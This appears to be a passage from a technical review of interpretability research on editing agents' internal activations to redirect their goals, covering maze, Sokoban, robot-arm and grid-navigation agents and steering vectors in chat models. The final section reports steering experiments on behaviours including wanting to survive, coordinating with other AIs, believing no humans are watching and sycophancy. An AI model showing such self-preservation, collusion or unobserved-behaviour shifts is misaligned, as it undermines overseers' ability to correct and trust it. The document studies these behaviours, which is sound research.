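When the researchers then shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whatever they contained. Starting with all 32 channels, they removed those they didn't need and found that 13 were enough to keep the agent out of a clamped region in every run. Removing one more channel could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

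The shuffled test shows that clamping acts on places and not on kinds of object, which makes it a poor way to give the agent a new target. To send the agent to the green key, a researcher has to know where the other objects are and clamp those regions. If the green key then moves into a clamped region, the agent will avoid it. The offset isn't tied to any position, so in principle the same offset could work wherever the keys are.

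The researchers also set a single channel to a chosen value at one position, in a forked maze with an object at the end of each arm. Different values in the same channel could draw the agent to different objects, which supports the idea that the activation level helps identify the target. However, most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so these edits show what the network can be made to do and are weaker evidence of how it normally chooses a target.

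### What varied in the tests

In the researchers' summary of the thesis, all the offset results come from the four-armed maze. They varied each object's position within its arm, so the edit didn't depend on one exact picture. But they searched for the best offsets in the same maze design they used for the reported results, so that design belongs to the discovery set. The reported rates are also the highest found in the search. Choosing the best value probably inflated the green key's result only slightly, because the effect is so large. Luck could account for more of the gem's 12.2% peak, which fresh runs at the chosen offset would test.

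The offset result is also harder to interpret if each object stayed in the same arm. The researchers describe shuffling objects between arms for the clamping test, but for the offset test they mention only random positions within each arm. If the green key was always in the right-hand arm, for example, an offset that made the agent turn right would have scored just as well as one that changed its target. Repeating the offset test at +4.8 with the objects shuffled between arms would show which of these the offset did.

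Most of the results also come from one of the 60 checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The spatial gating pattern appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels varied. An offset tuned on one checkpoint may therefore need retuning on another, and a separately trained network could differ more.

The behaviour of reinforcement learning agents can be tested much more widely. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) evaluated agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 environments outside their training conditions. They studied what agents learn from training, not the effects of edits, but found that salient features drive how agents generalise. In Heist, one simple check would be to change the colours. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via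 Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that wall and background colours can vary between levels. An offset at conv2a might be sensitive to such changes, since a change of only 0.1 altered which objects the agent collected.

### Why full levels could break the edit

Locks would directly test whether the offset changes the agent's target or only its record of progress. Suppose the green key is behind the blue lock. An agent that pursues the green key should fetch the blue key first to open the lock. An agent that computes as if it already had the blue key might go straight to the lock and get stuck. In the four-armed maze, both agents would walk to the green key.

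Success in a full level would be harder to interpret. The unedited agent also collects the blue key and then the green one, so an edited agent that does the same may not have changed. The two should differ afterward, when the unedited agent goes on to the red key, because an agent whose only target was the green key would have no reason to continue.

The offset could also cause trouble at this point, because the activations have already risen with the two keys the agent has collected, and the researcher is still adding 4.8 to them. The network might then compute as if the agent had the red key too, and send it toward a gem that is still locked away. The researcher could switch off the offset once the agent has the green key, but would then be tracking the agent's progress for it.

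Levels with fewer keys may need different offsets as well. The average activation seems to depend on how much of the maze the agent still has to visit, so a one-key level may start with about the same average activation that a three-key level reaches partway through. The same offset could move one game to its next stage and the other past its final stage. Larger mazes might also need a different offset, because the negative activations follow the corridors.

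An edit that imitates another stage is also limited to targets that the agent pursues at some stage. It could not make the agent seek a particular corner, for example, because no stage of Heist involves seeking one. For the targets that Heist does include, researchers could test the edit without training a new agent. The game already generates levels with different numbers of keys, and they could apply the same +4.8 offset in those levels.

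## A Sokoban agent given a different plan

The maze and Heist edits changed where an agent went, but researchers had to infer from its behaviour what the edits had altered. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers could read an agent's planned route from its activations, replace it with a different one, and see whether the agent followed the new route.

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and targets, and the player has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. In training, it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 0.01 for each step. The trained agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

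Unlike the maze agent, this one is recurrent, meaning it carries some activations from one step to the next. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Nobody gave the agent a planning procedure or a model of the game's rules.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k, which it multiplies by the square's 32 numbers, g, and adds up to get a score:

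score_k = w_k · g

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of ordinary levels and tested them on 1,000 episodes of other levels. They graded the probes by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. In the second layer, the box probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given only what was on the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, so the agent must have computed most of this information itself.

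When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was still working on a plan. Probes trained to predict the agent's move a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as a map of routes rather than a list of moves.

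### Sending the agent the long way round

To change the plan, the researchers added a probe's weights to the agent's memory at a chosen square:

g ← g + w_k

This always raises the probe's own score for answer k by w_k · w_k, so a changed prediction at that square doesn't show that the edit worked. The edit has to be tested by checking whether the agent behaves differently.

The researchers made two types of level by hand. In the first, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In the second, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short option.

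At every step, the researchers added the "never" direction to the squares of the short route. They also added the appropriate movement direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They edited each layer separately, using five trained probes and, as a control, five random probes with weights of similar size.

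| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did far better than the random ones in most of these comparisons. Bush and colleagues' examples also suggest that the agent made a new plan. After four steps, the probe detected a long route on the board, although the researchers had marked only its first square.

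The random probes' results for the agent's path varied widely. In the third layer, they worked in an average of 27.8% of levels, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have worked in more than 60%. Even a meaningless disturbance on the right squares can apparently divert the agent from a path. Part of the edit's success may therefore come from where the researchers placed it.

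The edits behind the main results used the probe's weights at their original strength. Much weaker or stronger edits worked less well. Leaving out the "never" part also lowered success, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

They found similar effects in three other networks, including one with no memory, after training new probes for each. In two of these networks, they had to multiply the probe's weights by 4. They seem to have discovered this using the test levels, which would make those levels part of the discovery set.

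### Why 200 levels are not 200 tests

Bush and colleagues tested each type of edit on 200 levels, but these came from only 25 designs, each rotated and reflected to make eight versions.

The eight versions help to show that the vectors for up, down, left and right all work, since the network doesn't treat all directions alike and a turned level needs a different direction vector. But the versions all have the same arrangement of walls and the same difference in length between the two routes. If the edit works in one version because the long route is only slightly longer, it will probably work in the other seven.

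In the extreme case, all eight versions of a design would always succeed or fail together, and the 200 results would carry no more information than 25. The 95% interval around the 80.6% success rate would then extend about 16 points either way, compared with 5 or 6 points for 200 independent levels. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere in between. The paper's standard deviation of 2.4 points for this result doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it measures how much the five probes differed on the same levels. For the agent's path, the 98.8% success rate means the edit must have worked in nearly every design.

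### A new plan for the same objective

The edit changed the agent's route, but its objective must still have been to get the boxes onto the targets, because a run counted as a success only if the agent solved the level. With a new objective, the agent would have aimed for a different outcome, such as leaving the boxes in a corner, and would have found its own routes to that outcome when the walls changed.

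Later work on a similar network makes it less likely that the edit changed even a lesser objective, a preference for short routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network extends possible routes a few squares at a time and tends to settle on the first one that connects a box to a target. It usually chooses short routes because they connect sooner. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one, but when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore doesn't seem to compare the lengths of complete routes, and an edit can make it take a long one without overruling any stored preference.

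The edits were also different in every level. For each design, a researcher had to find the squares on the short route, then choose a square and a direction to start the long one. The probe's directions kept their meaning, since weights learned in ordinary levels had the expected effect in specially built ones. But an edit copied from one level to another would mark the wrong squares, so there is no retained effect to calculate. The researcher has to supply the destination each time, as with the single-activation edit in the maze.

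### Levels the agent normally fails

Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They built 25 more level designs, again in eight versions each, with one box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The unedited agent pushed the first box straight onto its target, which blocked the corridor, so it solved none of the 200 levels. When it had to wait a few steps before moving, it solved most of them, so it had the necessary skill but acted before its plan was complete.

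The researchers tried three edits. One marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, another marked the first box to be pushed out of the way, and the third did both. These edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, but their success depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's step worked very well, while marking the box's push did no better than random weights. In the third layer, marking the push worked much better than marking the step.

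These tests show that the edits can do more than make the agent take a detour. But as with channel 121 in the maze agent, a higher success rate doesn't mean a stronger objective, because these edits only supplied a missing step in the plan.

### Plans in unusual levels

Bush and colleagues looked at the agent's plans in several kinds of level that it had never met in training, with five examples of each:

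- **No agent on the board.** The network still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some cases it later lost them.
- **Five or six boxes and targets.** The plans included the extra boxes.
- **A wall that appears after the first step.** The network replaced the blocked route with another.
- **A wall that disappears.** The network switched to the new, shorter route in three examples and kept the old one in two.

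These results suggest that the network's planning works well beyond its training levels. But in all these cases, the researchers only read the plan, so we can't infer that an edit would work there. A direct test would be to give the agent the long route and then block that route with a new wall. If the agent still has its old objective, it should find another way to solve the level.

### Edits in ordinary levels

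Bush's hand-made levels are much simpler than the hardest ordinary ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of the same design and tested edits at thousands of moments in hard levels. They report that they needed a more exact edit to see any effect there. Where Bush's method adds a fixed amount, theirs raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

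h ← h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

Here h is the network's state and p is the probe's weights for the chosen answer. If the score is already above α, the edit changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

The table shows how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The "average" column is the average over every alternative the researchers tried. In the "best case" column, a moment is a success if any alternative worked.

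| What the edit changed | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

These figures count single actions, while Bush's count whole levels, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the gap for the agent's own steps is large, with 7.1% here and over 90% in the hand-made levels. One possible reason, suggested by the 2025 study, is that the network's plan for the agent's own movement matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush's levels of this type, the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes.

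Two other observations fit the view that the objective stayed the same. Edits to a box's direction seemed to work only when the push wouldn't get the box stuck in an obvious way. And when the researchers stopped applying an edit that had put the agent on a poor route, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. But the researchers offer another explanation for both, which is that the edit changes only one square, so the rest of the network's state still contains the old plan, which conflicts with the edit.

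The edit to the next target comes closest to changing what the agent pursues, but it was the weakest of the four edits. Even if it had worked, it would have changed only the order in which the agent filled the targets. The probe predicted the next target poorly (F1 score of 54.3%), so the low success rate may reflect a bad direction vector.

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without probes. Individual channels in the same network each represent movement in one direction, such as "push the box right from this square". Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of 10,000 test moves. Editing the channels that hold only the immediate next action worked in up to 99.7% of cases, but that result is less interesting because those channels are close to the output, so an edit there can succeed without changing the plan.

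One edit in the same study did not require the researchers to mark any squares. In large levels, the planned routes faded before they reached the boxes, because the network had trained only on small boards. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2. The network could then solve a zigzag level on boards up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before, and another design up to 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the second design got stuck in a loop at the largest size. This edit carried over to several board sizes, but it improved the network's skill rather than changing its objective.

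An edit to the objective might take a similar form. Taufeeque and colleagues identified weights that respond to the colour of a target and start a route there, which the network then extends back toward the boxes. If a researcher changed these weights to respond to another kind of square, the same edit would apply in every level, and the network would have to find the squares and plan the routes itself. This would be a small version of Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. The researcher would probably have to change several sets of weights together, because the network also uses signals from the targets to stop a route when it arrives.

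## Robot and text-navigation agents built on language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a language model. It receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and produces movements for a robot arm. Because a VLA takes instructions, which none of the game agents did, researchers can compare the effect of an edit with the effect of giving the robot a different instruction.

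*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights, on LIBERO-Goal. The ten simulated tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. With plain instructions, OpenVLA completed 78% of the tasks.

Instructions were a poor way to forbid a task or change one partway through. When the researchers told the robot not to do a task, it did that task in 95 of 120 runs and completed no task in the other 25. When they changed the instruction mid-run, the robot switched to the new task only 35% of the time. An edit that reliably changed the goal could therefore control the robot better than instructions did in these tests.

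### Finding the goal in OpenVLA

Srivastava and Aqlan used activation patching to find where the model represents its goal. They ran OpenVLA on the same camera image with two instructions, c and d, that had the same number of tokens. They then copied some of the activations from the d run into the c run and measured the effect on the first token of the robot's action:

ρ = (LD − LD_c) / (LD_d − LD_c)

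LD is the difference between the model's scores for the two competing action tokens, and LD_c and LD_d are its values in the unpatched runs. A ρ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a ρ of 1 means it changed LD as much as giving the robot instruction d would.

Across 159 images, patching the instruction tokens gave a median ρ of 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last prompt token, from which the model directly produces the first action token, gave 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. The goal therefore seems to be in the instruction tokens in the early layers and to reach the last prompt token between layers 12 and 16.

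### Early edits and late edits

The researchers then tested edits in closed loop, where the robot acts, receives a new image and acts again until the run ends. Most of these tests used 18 runs, covering three pairs of tasks, each switched in both directions from three starting arrangements of the scene.

The most successful fixed edit added a vector to layer 8's activations at each token position in the instruction. Each vector was the average difference between the activations at that position under the two instructions, computed with images from other episodes. The edit made the robot do the other task in 12 of 18 runs.

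This effect is large and close to the most one could expect, because a robot that completes 78% of its tasks would complete about 14 of 18. The 12 successes are unlikely to be accidental, since OpenVLA always stalled when it failed with a plain instruction and never completed a different task. Patching the instruction tokens at layer 8 with activations from a second run also redirected 12 of 18. Averaging over other episodes therefore did not noticeably weaken the effect, although a test this small could miss a moderate reduction.

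At layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and one-time patches redirected none of 158 runs. Some of the vectors came partly from the same starting arrangements as the test, which should have made success more likely. However, the 158 runs cover many different edits, and 0 successes in 18 runs for one edit is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18%.

The late edits probably failed because OpenVLA generates an action one token at a time, with one token for each component of the movement. Each token depends on the prompt and on the components already generated. A one-time patch to the last prompt token at layer 16 changes the first component, but the model generates the second from a new, unedited token that can still draw on the original instruction. The rest of the movement then follows that instruction.

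Patching all the text tokens at layer 16 didn't help either, probably because the new action tokens pick up the goal from the unedited instruction in earlier layers. An edit at layer 8 comes early enough for every action token to receive the new goal.

A late edit can work if the researchers repeat it for every action token. Doing this redirected 7 of 18 runs at layer 16 and 15 of 18 at layer 24. At each step, the researchers had to run the model a second time with the other instruction and copy its activations. The patches show where the goal information is, but because they are not fixed edits, using them in a new scene would require a second run there.

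### From one action to a whole episode

Testing only the first component of an action would have made the layer-16 patch look very successful. Srivastava and Aqlan also measured how far an edit moved each component a from its value under the original instruction toward its value under the other one:

transfer = (a − a_c) / (a_d − a_c)

Transfer was measured offline, on recorded images, so the robot's movements didn't affect what it saw next. The one-time patch at layer 16 transferred 0.95 of the first component but at most 0.04 of five others. When the robot ran in closed loop, the patch never redirected it.

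The table lists the smallest transfer in any component that the researchers report for five of the edits.

| Edit | Smallest transfer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token patched once, layer 16 | 0.04 or less | 0 of 18 |
| A separate fixed vector for each action token | 0.47 | 0 of 18 |
| Every action token patched, layer 16 | at least 0.62 | 7 of 18 |
| Every action token patched, layer 24 | at least 0.81 | 15 of 18 |
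| Fixed vectors on the instruction tokens, layer 8 | at least 0.90 | 12 of 18 |

In these five cases, the weakest component predicts closed-loop success better than the first component does. A robot that moves the right distance forward but the wrong distance sideways will miss the object. The difference between 12 and 15 successes is too small to rank the last two edits.

The edit in the second row changed every component, with transfer ranging from 0.47 to 1.00, but the robot never completed the other task. One likely reason is that errors accumulate in closed loop. A movement partway between two tasks puts the arm in a position that belongs to neither, so the next image differs from those on which the researchers measured the edit.

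### What the OpenVLA test held out

The layer-8 vectors came from starting arrangements numbered below 40, and the researchers tested them on arrangements 45, 46 and 47. The scene, the ten tasks and the trained model stayed the same, so the 12 successes in 18 runs are a matched effect. They show that the edit works in new episodes of a familiar situation, but there is no second setting from which to calculate a retained effect.

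Rewording the instruction would be a simple next test. The edit adds a different vector at each token position in the instruction, so a paraphrase with an extra word could put the vectors on the wrong tokens. Before the test, the researchers would need to choose a rule for matching the vectors to the new words.

New tasks and layouts are harder to test because OpenVLA has trouble with them even without an edit. Srivastava and Aqlan gave it instructions that combined familiar objects and places in new ways. In five of 24 runs, it did a similar training task instead, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites earlier tests in which small changes to the objects' positions reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on every LIBERO task.

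### When the object moves

Grant and colleagues tested a different kind of edit in changed layouts, using a newer VLA called π0.5. Its vision-language part processes the image and the instruction, and its "action expert" generates the movements. The researchers recorded the action expert's activations while the robot did one task, then inserted them step by step while it was supposed to be doing another.

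When a real robot arm was instructed to put a soft toy in a bowl, inserting the activations for stacking blocks made it stack blocks instead in all 26 runs. The reverse edit worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without an edit, the arm never did the other task, and inserting random vectors of the same size made it do so only once in 48 runs.

The researchers then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the edited arm went to the object's old position and grasped empty air or whatever block was there. Without the edit, the arm went to the new position, so it was capable of finding the moved object.

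This edit was clearly context-bound, largely because of where the researchers made it. They replaced the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers, so the current image had little chance to affect the movement. The edit was closer to replaying a recorded movement than to giving the robot a new goal.

They also edited the vision-language part at the positions of the instruction tokens. In four of the five VLAs they studied, these edits made the robot choose the right task without any instruction, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. This fits Srivastava and Aqlan's finding that the instruction tokens are a good place to change the goal.

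A goal taken from the instruction tokens may still be tied to a place. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, studied π0, the predecessor of π0.5. For each task, Li averaged the activations of the instruction tokens over 20 demonstrations. Adding this average to a run with a blank instruction restored most of the robot's performance, raising success rates on three sets of tasks from 16–28% to 81–94%.

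Li then combined the averages for two tasks, T₁ and T₂, to produce a third. For example, a robot that can put cream cheese in a bowl and put a bowl on a cabinet may still fail to put cream cheese on the cabinet. The edit changes gradually during the run:

h ← h + (1 − 2m)(T₁ − T₂)

Here m rises from 0 to 1, so the edit first pushes the robot toward the first task and later toward the second. Across 20 new combinations, the edit raised π0's success rate from 9% to 83%. Switching from the first task's written instructions to the second's halfway through achieved 69%, so some of the gain did not require editing activations. Li also chose a faster transition for one of the 20 tasks because its two objects were close together, so that task belongs in the discovery set.

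The edit helped with tasks that π0 had never learned as a whole, but the places the robot had to reach were all familiar. In four of the tasks, Li put a new object in a familiar one's place and moved the familiar one elsewhere. To make the robot pick up orange juice from the wine bottle's old position, Li used the activations for picking up the wine bottle. The robot took the orange juice, although the wine bottle was still within reach. The average success rate on these four tasks was 85%.

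π0 seems to have learned "wine bottle" as the place where the bottle stood in training. Unedited VLAs had the same problem. When Li moved the target objects in another set of tasks, all four VLAs tested scored 0%, and their arms still went to the old positions. We can't expect an edit made from a model's own goal activations to follow an object if the unedited model only learned to go to a place.

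### Steering a robot toward a colour

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a real robot running π0.5 toward either red or yellow chips. They varied the chips' positions so that the robot couldn't succeed by repeating one movement.

They looked in the model's vision-language part for directions associated with words such as "red" and "crimson", or "yellow" and "golden", and chose six for each colour. They then added these directions to the activations while the instruction said only "Approach the chips". For each run, they compared the arm's smallest distances to the two groups of chips:

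Δd = d_yellow − d_red

A positive value means the arm came closer to the red chips. With ten runs per condition, the results for the colour directions overlapped those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, so the robot could evidently tell the chips apart. The researchers used only one steering strength, and chose the directions by their association with words rather than by their effect on the robot. Another strength or choice of directions might have worked.

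Jin and colleagues also scaled individual features from sparse autoencoders. On the real robot, this changed how close the arm came to the chips named in the instruction, but didn't reliably control which colour the arm approached.

One simulation experiment tested a feature that affected how high the robot lifted a bowl, using two instructions. When the robot was told to put the bowl on the stove, strengthening this feature by half raised the bowl 2.2 cm higher than strengthening a random feature. Under an instruction unrelated to handling objects, the difference was only 0.6 cm (95% interval −1.1 to 2.3 cm). The retained effect is therefore about 0.26 of the original, but the interval is wide enough to include both no effect and the full original effect. Compared with no edit, strengthening the feature under the unrelated instruction lowered the lift by 4.1 cm. The edit seems to have adjusted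 a movement the robot was already making, with no sign that it created a goal of lifting the bowl.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fixed edits also make robots worse at their tasks, and proposes continuously adjusting an edit's strength in response to feedback. This preserved task success better, but the learned version of the controller needs separate training for each task, so a new task would become part of the discovery set.

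One steering vector carried over from simulation to the real world. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) computes a vector that makes a navigation model reason before it acts, then tests it on a robot in eight real scenes. The vector was added whenever an operator judged that the robot had failed, and the robot recovered from 59.3% of these failures. The setting changed greatly, but the vector changed how the robot decided what to do, not its destination.

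### Patching an agent that reads a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour in grids described in text and tried to change its next move with activation patching. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two grids required different moves and the unedited model chose correctly in both, so a failed patch could not be due to the model's inability to solve the grids.

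The researchers copied activations between the two runs at four sites: all the tokens that describe the grid, only the tokens for the changed squares, the tokens just before the model starts to reason, and those just after it finishes. They patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, and none of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move. Patching all the layers at once always changed it when the patch covered the grid tokens or the token immediately before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

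The all-layer result is less impressive than it sounds. The rest of the model gets information about the grid only from the grid tokens' activations, so replacing them in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. Replacing the activations of the last token before the answer in every layer is close to copying the answer itself. As with the maze edits, neither patch changes the agent's objective.

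The single-layer failures suggest that the model can recover the original position from unpatched layers. Arghal and colleagues similarly conclude that the information is spread across layers. But they tested only three layers, and single-layer vectors do change many kinds of written answers, so these results don't show that every single-layer edit would fail.

### Editing the end of the reasoning

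In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They stopped the model at different points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. They then edited the activations of the last 12 or so reasoning tokens before this choice.

Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. The researchers also replaced the activations with those from a run that favoured a different move. Replacing only a small subspace never produced the intended move, while replacing the whole state of every token produced it 20.8% of the time. The 20.8% comes from the best layer they tried, so it may be somewhat inflated.

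Changing the written reasoning worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues present this as a gap between reading information from activations and using it to control behaviour. A classifier could predict from the edited tokens how settled the model was on a move, but that doesn't show what determines which move the model prefers.

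The timing of the edit may also matter. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens left. An edit to the last 12 tokens leaves nearly all of the reasoning unchanged, and the model can still use it when it answers. This would resemble the late edits to OpenVLA, which left the original instruction in place.

### Why a failed edit says nothing about generalization

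The edits behind the 0 in 456 and the 3.6% had no effect, or no more than a random direction, in the setting for which the researchers made them. Neither result is therefore evidence that edits to language model agents don't carry over to new settings. Testing the same edits in larger grids would show only whether they also fail there.

An edit can fail in the matched setting because the researchers chose the wrong layer, tokens, direction or strength, or because the model kept a second copy of the information elsewhere. Okcu and colleagues point out that they had no steering direction already known to work in this model, so we can't tell whether they chose a poor direction or whether this kind of edit has little effect at that site. In either case, the failure doesn't show whether a successful edit would keep working in a different grid.

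The two studies also measured only the next move. Even a successful edit of this kind would need testing over whole runs, because editing OpenVLA changed its first action component almost completely but never redirected the robot. For GPT-OSS-20B, researchers could start with a fixed edit that reliably sends the agent to a different object in new grids of the same size, then move that object, add walls or put the object behind a locked door.

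## Steering vectors under new wording and answer formats

Many steering vectors for written answers work on the kind of question that produced them, unlike the single-layer edits to GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers have tested whether these vectors still work when the surrounding instructions change, when the task is worded differently, and when the model has to write an answer instead of picking a letter.

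### What a pair of answer letters captures

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences in activations between paired prompts that end in the letters of opposite answers. A typical question, from a set about impatience, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

The two prompts are identical up to the last letter, which keeps most of the question's subject matter out of the difference. The letter itself does get in. As a simplified model, suppose that each difference Δᵢ has a behaviour part b and a letter part ℓ, where ℓ is the activation for "A" minus the activation for "B":

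Δᵢ = b + sᵢℓ

Here sᵢ is +1 if option A shows the behaviour and −1 if option B does. If A shows it in a share q of the questions, the average is

v = b + (2q − 1)ℓ

The letter part cancels when q = 0.5, but when q = 0.6 a fifth of it remains, and the vector pushes the model toward "A" whatever the question. Researchers therefore usually balance the letters, but balancing can't remove anything that all the matching answers share. Every example involves choosing from a printed list, so the vector may partly represent the behavior of picking the option that fits a trait, and that behavior has no obvious role in a conversation.

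Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the activations contained more than the answer letter. When they plotted the main directions of variation, the activations always separated by letter. From about a third of the way through the layers, they also separated by behaviour. For refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10. The later layers therefore represent the behaviour, although the average may still include some of the format.

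Researchers also extract the vector at one position, the token that holds the answer letter, and add it at others. In a multiple-choice test, they add it one token earlier, before the model has chosen an answer, and in free writing they add it at every token of the response.

### Forty behaviours under changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of these vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions, whose topics included political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes to power and shutdown. They built each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose a layer, and tested it on the remaining 50%.

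Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The model's propensity to show a trait is

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(opposite answer)

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average m at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. With a slope of 1, raising the coefficient by 1 would move a choice from 50% to 73% in favour of the trait. A negative slope means the vector moves choices away from the trait.

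Even with unchanged prompts, the effect varied greatly from question to question. For many of the less steerable behaviours, nearly half the questions had a negative slope. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals had a fairly consistent effect, with the slopes for most questions clustered around a high value. The slopes for the impatience questions fell into two separate groups.

Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters, and "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, but the vectors still worked better toward some answers than others. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the matching answer was B, while one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Most vectors worked better toward "Yes". An ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't produce this result, because it would raise m equally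 at every coefficient and leave the slope unchanged. Balancing removes the letter from the average, but the model can still respond to the vector differently for each letter.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompts changed. For the trait of believing that no humans are watching, they added a sentence telling the model either that it believed this or that it believed the opposite. The sentence went in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, or at the start of the user's message. They made some vectors from ordinary prompts and tested them with a supportive or opposing user message. They made others from prompts with a supportive system prompt and tested them with an opposing user message, or the reverse.

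Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts usually stayed easy to steer when the prompts changed. The rank correlation between the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors worked less well on average under changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, and several concepts were brittle. The correlations don't measure this loss, because they would equal 1 even if every slope fell by half.

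Tan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the slope of the moved vector by the slope of a vector built under the new prompt. Unlike the retained effect, this ratio doesn't fall just because the new prompt makes the model harder to steer with any vector. They found that vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though the correlations between transfer and the difference in behaviour were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). They point out that this is inconvenient for anyone who wants to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

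### Which behaviours survived an opposing instruction

Tan and colleagues analyse the changed prompts across all their concepts together, so an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues is more informative about individual behaviours. They added their vectors to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with no special system prompt, with a prompt to show the behaviour, and with a prompt to show its opposite. The table shows how many percentage points the average probability of the matching answer rose or fell when α went from 0 to 1.

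| Behaviour | No special prompt | Supportive prompt | Opposing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to survive | +28 | +26 | +28 |
| Hallucination | +24 | +35 | +21 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | +17 | +20 | +21 |
| Preferring immediate reward | +17 | +13 | +9 |
| Accepting changes to its goals | +26 | +14 | +6 |
| Refusal | +8 | −3 | +9 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | −3 | −4 | −3 |

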